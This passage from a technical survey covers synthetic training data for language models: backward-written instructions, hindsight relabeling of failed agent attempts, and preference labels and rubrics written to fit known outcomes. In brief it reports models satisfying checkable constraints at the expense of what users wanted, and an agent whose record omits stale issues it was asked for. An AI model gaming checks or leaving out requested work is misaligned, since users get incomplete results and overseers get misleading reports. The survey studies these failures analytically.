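Collecting human preferences for very long texts is impractical, because few annotators can compare two 4,000-word stories against ten requirements. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) instead compares two instructions for the same text. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction for each of 20,000 human-written texts, mostly fiction and other book-length writing. Each instruction had a main goal and about ten constraints. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a second version with small edits to the constraints so that the text no longer satisfied them. Human readers checked 30 of the original instructions and found that the texts fully satisfied about 87% of the constraints.

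Each example now has one fixed text y, a true instruction x_w and a corrupted one x_l. The training loss adds a second term to ordinary fine-tuning:

L = L_SFT − λ log σ( log [ odds(y|x_w) / odds(y|x_l) ] ), with odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

Here λ sets the weight of the new term, and σ is the logistic function. A model that ignores the instruction gives y the same probability under the true and false instructions, so the ratio is 1 and the term stays at λ log 2, no matter how well the model writes. The term falls below that value only if the model makes y more likely under the true instruction than under the false one. Of these methods, this is the most direct attempt to train dependence on the instruction.

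The new loss worked by the measure closest to the training objective. With one constraint in the instruction, the original Mistral model gave the text a higher probability under the true version 62.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Ordinary fine-tuning on Suri raised this to 81.2%, and the new loss raised it to 98.4%. But when human annotators checked the two fine-tuned models' writing against 321 constraints across 30 tasks, the models fully satisfied 67% and 68% of the constraints, and each failed 16% outright.

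A model can thus become much better at recognizing which instruction fits a text without getting better at following instructions when it writes. Pham and colleagues trained recognition on one constraint at a time, while the writing test had about ten at once, which may explain some of the gap. The recognition score may also be inflated, because GPT-4 Turbo made all the corruptions and a model could learn to detect signs of GPT-4 Turbo's editing. Pham and colleagues leave this possibility for later work. The new loss improved the writing in other ways, since annotators preferred texts from the model trained with it in about 70% of comparisons, for their coherence, detail and readability.

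Suri is suited only to long-form writing. When Liu and colleagues added 10,000 of its pairs to Llama 3's training data, the model's FollowBench score dropped to 3.2, and its AlpacaEval answers shrank to about 3% of their former length.

### Removing the seed data

All the backward models so far depend on human-written pairs or on a model that somebody has already instruction-tuned. In Cycle-Instruct, Shen and colleagues try to do without either. They split raw text into paragraphs and treat any paragraph with a question mark as a question and the rest as answers. The base model tidies each one into a standalone question or answer. Two copies of it then train each other:

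1. The question-to-answer model writes answers to the real questions.
2. The answer-to-question model learns to recover the real questions from those answers.
3. It then writes questions for the real answers.
4. The question-to-answer model learns to recover the real answers from those questions.

Every training step uses synthetic text as the input and real text as the target, as in back-translation. An optional filter runs each synthetic input through the model that works in the opposite direction, then drops the 5% of pairs whose reconstruction is furthest from the original text.

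Shen and colleagues compared this method with seeded versions, whose backward models were trained on 5 to 20% of the human-labelled or GPT-4-labelled pairs. On text from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.6 across four tests with the method, or 51.1 when the filter was added. The best seeded version scored 49.6, and training on a full set of pairs labelled by GPT-4o mini scored 51.0. On Dolly, a dataset of varied human-written tasks, the filter made no real difference. The method scored 51.1 there, against 48.0 for the best seeded version and 53.5 for training on all the labelled pairs.

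The Dolly results also show that the usual check on pairs, rating how well the question matches the answer, can miss vague questions. GPT-4o mini gave the seeded backward models between 9.2 and 9.5 out of 10 on this measure, but their instructions were generic, and training on them barely improved the base model. A reconstruction filter penalizes vagueness, but it may favor questions that give away most of the answer, because those make the answer easiest to reconstruct.

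Cycle-Instruct's effect on instruction following is harder to judge because its four main tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. Shen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, where their models beat fully supervised models on raw documents and fell slightly behind them on the general instruction datasets.

### Pretraining on backward-written pairs

By 2026 researchers had applied the idea to pretraining. For *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) gathered about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines and forums, and turned about 18 million of them into templates with slots, such as a request to compare one entity with another. For each web document, a retrieval model found six templates that could be answered from the document. A small language model filled in the slots and assembled an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. A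 judge model discarded pairs rated below 4 out of 5, and more than a billion pairs remained.

This pipeline takes the form of its requests from real users rather than from a backward model, so the generated instructions should be less likely to copy the style of a small seed set. The document still determines which requests appear, and Patel and colleagues found that long, complex templates were hard to match.

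FineInstructions pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. With 300 billion tokens, the FineInstructions model scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mix of academic questions, compared with 24.0% for ordinary pretraining. It also won 63.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the ordinary model. Some of that lead must come from format, because the ordinary model had never been trained to answer requests. The fairer comparison is with a model pretrained on synthetic questions and answers from an earlier project, Nemotron-CC. That model scored 27.1% on MixEval and lost 76.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with the FineInstructions model. But it was trained on questions attached to their source documents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the instructions either. The paper's three benchmarks measure answer quality or knowledge, not whether a model follows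 constraints.

Other developers rewrite the documents without adding instructions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens made by rephrasing web text.

### Instruction following without instructions

The main evidence for most of these methods is their chat win rates. These win rates don't by themselves show that the generated instructions taught the models to follow instructions, because a model can make large gains on the same kind of test without being trained on any instructions.

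Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA dataset, replacing every instruction with an empty string. They compared each model with a version trained on the full instruction-response pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Untuned Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of comparisons, and the response-only version won 43.3%. For OLMo 7B, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

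Because the instruction was always empty, training could not have taught these models how a response should depend on it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the models had learned this in pretraining. They tested this by measuring how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a good response for a different one. Untuned Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. On this account, the untuned model can already match replies to requests but gives all such replies a low probability compared with other continuations of the text, and fine-tuning on responses raises the probability of replies in general.

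They ruled out one simpler explanation, that responses often begin by restating the instruction. Fewer than 10% of LIMA responses do, and removing the restatements left OLMo's result almost unchanged. Instruction data in the pretraining corpus is harder to rule out, so they included OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally added any.

Even the responses do not have to be typical. Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests after training only to write poems from titles, and 23.7% after training only on school mathematics. Training on chess games gave no improvement. A hand-written adjustment with three rules reached 24.4%. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew, made it less likely to repeat itself, and changed how likely it was to use 15 particular words.

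*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports a similar experiment that removed both the instruction and the marker for the user's turn. The models could still respond to instructions afterward, which the paper also attributes to pretraining.

Neither experiment shows that instructions in the training data are useless, since models trained on full pairs still won more often than they lost. But the rise from almost no wins to 43% came from the responses alone, so a similar rise in a backtranslation experiment wouldn't by itself show that the generated instructions caused it.

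### What the gains prove

The rewriting experiments fit this reading well. Chen and colleagues gained 14.6 points, and Nguyen and colleagues 4.3, by changing the responses and keeping the instructions. Better prose could account for much of that gain, but rewriting also removes material that the instruction didn't ask for, so it may strengthen the link between instruction and response. A cleaner control would train on the same rewritten responses with the instructions removed or shuffled. The ablations above instead change the filter, the response or the constraints.

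Constraint benchmarks offer more direct evidence of instruction following, because a fluent answer still fails if it ignores a word limit. Liu and colleagues found that a model's chat win rate can rise while it follows instructions less closely. When they added back-and-forth data to Qwen2.5, its chat win rate rose from 10.9% to 12.6%, but the share of instructions it followed completely fell from 47.7% to 45.3%. With Llama 3 tuned on another dataset, the chat win rate rose from 5.2% to 9.0%, while the proportion of constraints met on a separate benchmark fell from 0.50 to 0.47. These drops are small, and both scores improved on the other Llama model.

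Careful curation might fix this. Pairs whose instruction doesn't match the response teach the model to ignore what it is asked, so removing them should make the instruction matter more. Li and colleagues' finding that unselected data never helped is consistent with that, but their filter also removed badly written passages, so either effect could explain the gain in win rate. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that curation improves instruction following. It tested several ways of selecting a better subset of ordinary instruction data, and the gains in knowledge and answer quality did not carry over to IFEval, where training on the full dataset worked best.

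The evidence for a benefit is stronger for constraints. AIR raised FollowBench scores by 9.7 and 11.4 points on models that could already follow instructions, and its ablations link part of a similar gain to the constraints themselves. Qi and colleagues' advantage over instruction backtranslation is smaller, and some of it may come from their extra training objective. I expect the benefit is real in both cases, because training can teach a model to use a constraint that accurately describes one response and not another.

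A high IFEval score may partly reflect practice on familiar kinds of constraint. Developers now often train on checkable constraints with reinforcement learning, and *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way beat a CRAB-trained model on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that such training pushed most IFEval categories above 90% but left room for improvement on IFBench, a newer test with different constraints. Models can also satisfy the constraints at the expense of what the user wanted. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that rewarding simple checks can encourage this, so their benchmark scores the main task alongside the constraints.

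## What does a model learn when a failed attempt is given a new goal?

Unlike the constraint methods above, which start from acceptable responses, hindsight relabeling takes failed attempts and gives each one a goal that the agent did achieve. The technique comes from robotics, where researchers used it alongside rewards. Language-model versions often omit the rewards, and most objections concern what is lost without them.

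### Hindsight Experience Replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of learning hockey. A player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little or nothing from the shot, because it earned no reward. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

The method needs a policy π(a|s,g), a rule for choosing action a in state s when the goal is g. It then works as follows:

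1. The agent attempts a goal g, and the algorithm stores every step with g and the reward earned.
2. The algorithm picks another goal g′ that the attempt did reach, such as its final state.
3. It recomputes the reward for every step under g′ and stores the steps a second time.
4. It trains the policy on both copies, using an "off-policy" method, which can learn from actions chosen in pursuit of something else.

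Reusing the steps is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. For example, the same shot sends the puck along the same path wherever the player meant it to go.

In a toy version, the agent must turn one random string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step until the strings match. For long strings, an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will almost never receive any other reward. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabeling solved it for strings of up to 50.

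### What imitation leaves out

Later methods dropped the rewards and treated each relabeled attempt as a demonstration to copy. The policy is then trained to maximize

E[ log π(a | s, g′) ]

over recorded states and actions, where g′ is a goal the agent reached later in the same attempt. This is supervised fine-tuning with the goal in the place of the instruction, so it is easy to apply to a language model.

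Unlike this objective, reinforcement learning with recomputed rewards still counts a failed attempt as a failure, because Andrychowicz and colleagues always store the attempt with its original goal as well as the new one. The algorithm can also use the rewards to estimate how well each action works on average, and favour the best one. Imitation only copies actions in proportion to how often they came before g′ in the data. If an action reached g′ ten times and missed it ninety times, it contributes ten demonstrations for g′, and the ninety misses become demonstrations for other goals.

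### Relabeling a model's answers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, treat the instruction as the goal and the model's output as the actions. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". In the relabeling phase, a script checks each answer and, if it is wrong, changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on all the pairs with the loss

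L = L_supervised + α L_contrastive + β L_entropy

The first term is the imitation objective with its sign reversed, and the last keeps the samples varied. The contrastive term is

L_contrastive = −Σᵢ log [ exp(Pᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Pᵢₖ) ]

where Pᵢₖ is the log-probability of output i given the instruction and question of example k. It falls when each output is more likely under its own instruction and question than under the others in the batch. Zhang and colleagues added it so that the model would not learn to give the same output whatever the instruction.

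They tested FLAN-T5-large, a small model from Google, on twelve reasoning tasks. Its accuracy averaged about 68%, compared with 56% when they discarded its wrong answers and trained it only on its correct ones. More than half of that difference came from two tasks that involve tracking objects as people swap them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers averaged 64%.

The new instruction in this method conveys only whether the answer was right. Other methods add more text. STaR gives a model the correct answer to a problem it failed and has it write new reasoning. Inoculation prompting adds a request for an unwanted behaviour that the response already shows.

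Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put both halves of a preference pair into one training sequence: the question, then "Bad:" and the rejected answer, then "Good:" and the preferred one. With mᵢ equal to 1 for the words of the answers and 0 for the feedback, the model maximizes

Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The model is given the feedback but isn't trained to write it. Because the two answers are often similar, a model could do well by copying the first one into the second, so Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier words. At test time, the prompt ends with "Good:".

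Human raters preferred the resulting summaries in 45% of comparisons with a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, preferred that model's summaries in 31%, and rated the rest as ties. Against a model trained on single answers, each marked good or bad, the figures were 42% and 30%. The second comparison comes closer to testing the sequence format, because both models learned from good and bad answers.

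In both methods, the labels are true as long as the grades are correct. Because the labels don't include reasons why an answer was good, they contain no false reasons.

### Rewriting the request for an agent

Relabeling a robot's attempt is simple because its final position can serve as the new goal. For a web agent, someone has to work out what the agent accomplished and express it as a request that a user might make. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, uses language models for this:

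1. A filter classifies the failure and discards records that crashed or contain serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. A model lists what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the record.
3. GPT-4o mini writes a new request that would make the record a complete success, with the old request as a guide to style and difficulty.
4. Qwen2.5-72B reads the new request with the full record and decides whether the record satisfies it. If not, GPT-4o mini can try again, up to three attempts in all.
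5. A script turns the accepted pairs into training data.

In the supervised examples, the model learns to produce the record given the new request. In the DPO examples, only the request differs between the two sides, so training makes the record more likely under the new request than under the old one. *Suri* used the same kind of contrast between a true and a false instruction. Here the contrast also preserves some of the information that the attempt failed.

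Ding collected 3,000 failed records from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and 5,000 from ToolBench, where agents call outside software. The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the WebArena records and 75.5% of the ToolBench records. Human annotators sampled the accepted pairs and judged 97.1% of those from WebArena and 96.0% of those from ToolBench to be valid. Relabeling the WebArena records cost $2.98.

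On tasks kept out of training, AgentHER beat training on successful records alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points, across four models and both benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena, Ding also removed parts of the method:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Successful records only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER, with random requests instead of written ones | 20.4% |
| AgentHER, without the DPO examples | 24.0% |
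| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Even random requests gave a gain of 2.6 points, about 30% of the total. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on more agent behaviour, whatever the request. Models similarly learned to answer when trained on responses without instructions. The other 6.1 points are better evidence that matching the request to the record matters.

### The missing constraint

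The first of Ding's two worked examples begins with a request to list which of a user's open issues on a software project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, kept the 8 with recent updates, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". GPT-4o mini wrote a new request to list all the user's open issues with their labels and update dates. Both models accepted it on the grounds that the record contained all 11 issues with the required details.

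The record's counts show that three issues had no recent update, so the agent's conclusion was wrong. The record isn't a good answer to the new request either, because the agent applied a filter that the new request doesn't mention and its final answer covers only 8 issues. A model trained on this pair would practice leaving out part of what the user asked for. One example can't disprove the measured precision of 97%, but this one was chosen to illustrate the method, and two models approved it.

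In the second example, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open on Sundays after 9 p.m. The agent found a well-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The new request is for the best-rated one and drops the requirements for a star and late hours, which the verification notes describe as "satisfied vacuously".

This pair may be a good demonstration, but of an easier task. Constraint violations made up 31% of the WebArena failures, and relabeling tends to remove the constraint the agent violated. When it does, the supervised examples contain no practice in meeting that constraint. The DPO examples discourage the old behaviour under the old request, but they don't show a better one, such as telling the user that no restaurant qualifies.

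One remedy is to choose the new goal more carefully. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) compares each attempt with earlier ones on a sample of possible tasks, and relabels it with the task on which it ranks highest. For a web agent, that would mean preferring a request that this attempt satisfies and most others do not. "Find an Italian restaurant" would rank low because almost any search satisfies it.

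### Running the new task

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) also have a model write a task that fits a failed record, but they then run the agent again on the new task. About half of the failures became successes this way, which is well below AgentHER's acceptance rates. The agents and tasks differ, but a lower rate is to be expected, because succeeding on a new run is harder than convincing a judge with the old record.

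BREW extracts lessons from the successful and failed runs and organizes them into a knowledge base of short written procedures, such as how to export a document in an office program. The agent looks up the relevant procedures when it gets a new task, and its weights aren't trained. With the knowledge base, the success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, rose from 53.3% to 61.7% for an agent using OpenAI's o3 and from 63.0% to 68.3% for one using GPT-5.2. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, it rose from 56.6% to 62.5%. The whole system produced these gains, and relabeling is a small part of it. Because the lessons are stored as text, a developer can read a bad one and delete it.

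### When success was luck

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The gamble pays 1 or −5 with equal chance, so it loses 2 on average. Past attempts used both actions equally often:

| Past attempts | Number | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 50 | 1 |
| Gamble, won | 25 | 1 |
| Gamble, lost | 25 | −5 |

A developer who wants a return of 1 trains the agent to imitate the 75 attempts that achieved it. Of these, 25 were gambles, so the agent learns to gamble one time in three. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, although the safe action always returns 1. More data of the same kind would not help, because a third of the successful attempts would still be gambles.

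This is a simplified version of an example by Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*. They prove that, even with unlimited data, an imitator can reliably achieve a goal only if

p(next state | history, actions) = p(next state | history, actions, goal reached)

In other words, knowing that an attempt reached its goal must give us no further information about how chance events turned out. The gamble violates this condition because it wins half the time overall but always wins in the attempts that returned 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, an agent trained by imitation won about 57% of its games, and it did no better with 20 times as much data (5 million steps).

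AgentHER's verification doesn't address this problem. Ding argues that with a perfect judge, every accepted pair would be a correct example of its new goal, but a winning gamble is also a correct example of how to get 1. To know that gambling was a poor choice, the judge would have to see the losing gambles, which have been relabeled with other goals or thrown away.

Web pages are more predictable than dice, but Paster and colleagues include cases where the agent can't see everything relevant, such as conversations. A coding agent might install a patch without running the tests. If the patch works, the record becomes a demonstration of installing a patch, but if it breaks the site, the record becomes a demonstration of something else or is too damaged to use. A model trained on the successful records learns that skipping the tests is one way to install a patch. BREW's second run would catch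 only some of these cases, because half of all winning gambles win again.

### How imitation can lower performance

In the gambling case, imitation still improves on the original behaviour, which averaged −0.5. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that it can also leave an agent worse than before. They show that the policy learned by imitating relabeled attempts satisfies

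π_new(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) β(a | s)

Here Q measures how likely action a is to lead to goal g, and β is the agent's average behaviour in state s across all the goals it was pursuing. Bayes' rule applies as it does to backward-written instructions, with actions in place of texts and goals in place of instructions. Multiplying by Q improves the policy, but averaging across goals first can worsen it by more, because the average includes actions that the agent chose for other goals.

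In a simple example, a hockey player with an unreliable stick shoots at two targets, left and right, and the coach calls for each equally often. Each shot hits the target the player aims at 60% of the time and the other target 40% of the time. The player already aims at the called target on 90% of shots, and so hits it on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of shots.

Relabeling changes each shot's goal to the target it hit. Averaged over both calls, the player aims left half the time, so 60% of the shots that hit the left target were aimed at it and 40% at the right target. An imitator told to hit the left target therefore aims left only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A second round of relabeling and imitation leaves it at 52%, but Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in some environments, each further round makes the agent worse.

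To correct this, they train a second policy, π_N(a|s), that imitates the same actions without seeing any goal. They then multiply the original policy by π(a|s,g)/π_N(a|s), which cancels the averaging. For the left target, this multiplies the player's 90% chance of aiming left by 0.6/0.5 and the remaining 10% by 0.4/0.5. After rescaling, the player aims left 93% of the time and hits on 58.6% of shots, close to the maximum of 60%.

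The harm also disappears if the developer cares about only one goal and keeps collecting new attempts at it. In the gambling case, a second round of data from the imitator would reduce the share of gambles from one in three to one in five, and a third round to one in nine. The average return would rise from 0 to 0.4 and then to 0.67. A fixed archive of old attempts allows only the first round.

The theory doesn't imply that relabeled imitation usually fails. On standard goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. It improved the median by 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made some actions much more common than others, and by 62% when they did the same with goals. Averaging does little damage when different goals lead the agent to different states or call for similar actions. The first condition probably helps language agents, because a shopping task and a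 coding task involve different pages. But requests on the same website share many pages, and real users ask for some things far more often than others.

### Putting the failures back

Paster and colleagues keep imitation but change what the agent conditions on. Their method, ESPER, clusters past attempts by what the agent did, not by how chance events turned out. One network assigns the clusters and is penalized if they help a second network predict what happens next. ESPER then labels each attempt with the average return of its cluster. In the gambling case, the safe attempts are labeled 1 and all the gambles, including the winning ones, are labeled −2. An agent asked for a return of 1 then always chooses the safe option.

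In the game 2048, ESPER raised the win rate from 57% to 81%. Paster and colleagues tested it only on goals defined by returns, and it needs a good model of how the environment behaves. A cruder equivalent for a language agent would run the same approach several times and label it with its success rate, which would take several times as much compute.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, bring back the original goal. They train a network p_θ to estimate the chance that an action leads to a goal, and they use each attempt twice. For the relabeled goal, the target is 1. For the original goal g, the loss is

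E[ γ^(T−t) H( p_θ(success at g | s, a), p_φ(s_T, g) ) ]

where H is cross-entropy and p_φ is a learned estimate of how close the final state s_T came to g. The factor γ^(T−t) gives less weight to actions taken long before the end. An attempt that ended far from its original goal now counts as evidence against the actions that led there.

If every past attempt in the gambling case was aiming for 1, the gamble appears 25 times as a relabeled success and 50 times under its original goal, where it won 25 times and lost 25 times. Weighted equally, these give an estimated success rate of 50/75, or two-thirds. That is too high, but it's still below the safe action's rate of 1, so the agent, which picks the action with the highest estimate, chooses the safe one. The experiments cover goals that can be compared with the agent's observations, such as positions. A request in ordinary language would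 need a judge to decide how close the agent came to fulfilling it.

*RELACE* avoids relabeling the goal altogether. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, use hindsight only to decide which actions deserve credit for the reward. After an attempt, the model scores each of its actions twice: once in the original context, giving p, and once with the final outcome added to the context, giving p^H. The ratio p^H/p is high when knowing the outcome makes the action look more plausible. Dividing by the average ratio for the attempt, and limiting extreme values, gives a weight ρ. The credit for the action at step t of T is then

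ρ × γ^(T−t) × R

where R is the reward the attempt earned at its original goal. Training compares this credit with that of other actions taken in the same situation, and adds it to an overall comparison of the attempts.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RELACE completed 96.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and 79.4% of the shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated store. GiGPO, a similar method without hindsight, scored 90.9% and 73.8%. Weighting by p^H alone gave 75.8% on WebShop, so most of the gain there came from dividing p^H by p. This corrects for actions that were likely all along, which also score highly in hindsight.

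Chakrabarti and Indurthi say their weights measure "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". A model that knows the ending can find an irrelevant step plausible, just as people can explain choices they never made. But a bad weight has more limited consequences than a rewritten goal. It can give credit to the wrong action, but this credit is zero for every action in an attempt that earns zero reward.

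## How are preferences and criteria written to fit a known label?

Hindsight relabeling starts from an attempt and looks for a goal that the attempt achieves. Preference data can also be written backward, in two ways. A developer can decide which reply will win and then write the replies to match. The main risk is then a wrong label, because the reply that was meant to lose may turn out to be better. A developer can also take a pair that somebody has already labelled and write a criterion to fit the label. That criterion may be false even if the label is right.

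### Writing replies to earn a label

To make synthetic preference data, one model usually writes two replies first and another model then picks the better one, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The second model makes mistakes, especially when the replies are similar in quality, and each mistake becomes a wrong label.

RLCD, or reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, removes the judge. Yang, Klein and colleagues proposed it in 2023. A model answers the same question under two contrasting prompts, one asking for a good reply and one for a bad reply, and the answer to the first prompt automatically gets the winning label. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, object that the two prompts typically contrast a single quality, such as helpfulness, which limits the variety of the replies. Their own method works as follows:

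1. A model writes a reply to the prompt.
2. A program decides whether the second reply will be better or worse.
3. The model receives the first reply, this decision and a list of qualities such as relevance, completeness and accuracy, and rewrites the reply accordingly.
4. Optionally, a judge checks the pair and removes it if the label looks wrong.

Told to make an ibuprofen answer worse in coverage, for example, the model might drop the warning about kidneys.

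Shen and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 to generate extra data for three existing preference datasets, which have 15,000 to 93,000 training pairs each. The table shows how accurately a small reward model, Gemini Nano-1, predicted held-out labels.

| Training data | Answers based on Wikipedia | General requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Original + RLAIF | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
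| Original + RLCD | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Original + RMBoost | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

RMBoost's lead over RLCD seems to come from the list of qualities. Without the list, RMBoost's accuracy fell to 63.7%, 88.3% and 75.8%, slightly below RLCD on all three datasets. But when a larger reward model, Gemini Nano-2, trained on synthetic pairs alone, RLCD was ahead by less than a point each time.

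Shen and colleagues explain the advantage over RLAIF with a weight β, which compares how often a method produces an example with how often correctly labelled data would contain it. Training on the synthetic data is then equivalent to training on correct data with each example weighted by β, so the ideal value is 1. For RMBoost,

β = [ p(l) p(y₂|x, y₁, l, I) ] / [ p\*(l|x, y₁, y₂) p(y₂|x) ]

where l is the label chosen in advance, y₁ and y₂ are the replies, I is the rewriting instruction, and p\* is the probability that a correct judge would give that label. They cancel p(l) against p\* on the grounds that each pair can also appear in the opposite order with its label flipped. What remains depends only on how natural the rewritten reply is.

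This step looks mistaken. Flipping makes each position win equally often, but it doesn't change which reply is better. If a rewrite meant to damage a reply improves it, p\* is close to zero and β is very large, just as when an RLAIF judge makes an error. The case for RMBoost therefore depends on the empirical claim that models are better at making a reply worse on request than at comparing two replies. The experiments give some support for this, because skipping the final check by a judge lowered performance by at most 1.2 points.

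A losing reply can be accurate and fluent if it answers a different question. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a model answers the user's instruction, then invents a related instruction and writes a good answer to that one. The second answer becomes the losing reply to the original instruction. For example, if the user asks whether daily ibuprofen is safe for back pain, the losing reply might discuss ibuprofen for a child's fever.

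Wang and colleagues applied this to 20,582 reasoning requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to train a judge that writes out its reasoning. For each pair, the current judge produced 15 pieces of reasoning, each with a verdict. The researchers kept one whose verdict matched the built-in label, or dropped the pair if none did. They then trained Llama 3 70B on the kept reasoning and repeated the process with the improved judge.

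After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two replies, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 annotated examples, reached 85.6%. Gains on other tests were smaller. Agreement with human judgements on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. A reply to the wrong question is bad in one particular way, so the judge probably learned mostly to check whether a reply addresses the request, which is less useful when both replies do.

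The advantage of all three methods over criteria written afterward is that the developer knows roughly why the losing reply lost, because the instruction that produced it specifies the flaw. The rewriting can still introduce other differences between the replies. With both RLCD and RMBoost, preferred replies tended to be longer than rejected ones, although RMBoost's reply lengths were closer to those in the original data.

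### Principles and personas inferred from labels

In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to label pairs of replies. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, begin with the labels and look for the constitution. They want a list c of at most n principles that maximizes

agreement( p_o, p_M(c) )

where p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that model M assigns when it has the list. Their algorithm has five steps:

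1. A model looks at one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the label, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for a reply or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to recover the labels or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

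GPT-4o agreed with human labels from AlpacaEval about as often with a constitution as without one, because its default choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label, wrote constitutions from 65 of the reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time by default and 66% of the time with a constitution. With 324 pairs for writing and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a principle that fits the data is only useful to a model that can follow it when it conflicts with the model's default choices. When Findeis and colleagues left out the steps that test and filter principles, agreement dropped on every dataset.

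They also used the method to look for biases. GPT-4o mini generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, and they picked out the suspicious ones and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. A preference for numbered lists predicted 73% of the AlpacaEval labels to which it applied. A preference for neutrality over information predicted 58% of labels in PRISM, which covers many controversial topics. It predicted only 41% in Chatbot Arena, so the opposite principle would have done better there.

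A persona describes the user, not the reply. Balepur and colleagues (2025) infer one persona for the chosen reply and another for the rejected one, which treats the rejected reply as the right answer for somebody else. A persona is easy to make up from one choice but more constrained when it has to fit many.

Pitis and colleagues tested such descriptions on five artificial users. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test pairs as each user would, then tried to infer each user's profile from some of their choices on other prompts. A reward model used the inferred profile to predict the remaining choices. Its accuracy averaged 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile.

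The test prompts were new, so a profile that only restated the known choices would not have helped. One user was harder to predict than the averages suggest, with 32 choices raising accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%. Real people are likely to be harder to describe than these five users, because the same model made the users' choices and inferred their profiles.

### Rubrics drawn from contrasts

Other pipelines write criteria for individual prompts. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues show GPT-4.1 mini a prompt and its ranked replies. The model first extracts "hard rules", the explicit requirements in the prompt. It then lists specific reasons the higher-ranked reply is better and restates each as a general principle. For the ibuprofen pair, "B lists the people who should avoid the drug" might become "The response states important exceptions to its advice". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges the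 replies with the finished rubric, and a consistency filter discards the rubric if Gemini's verdict contradicts the original ranking.

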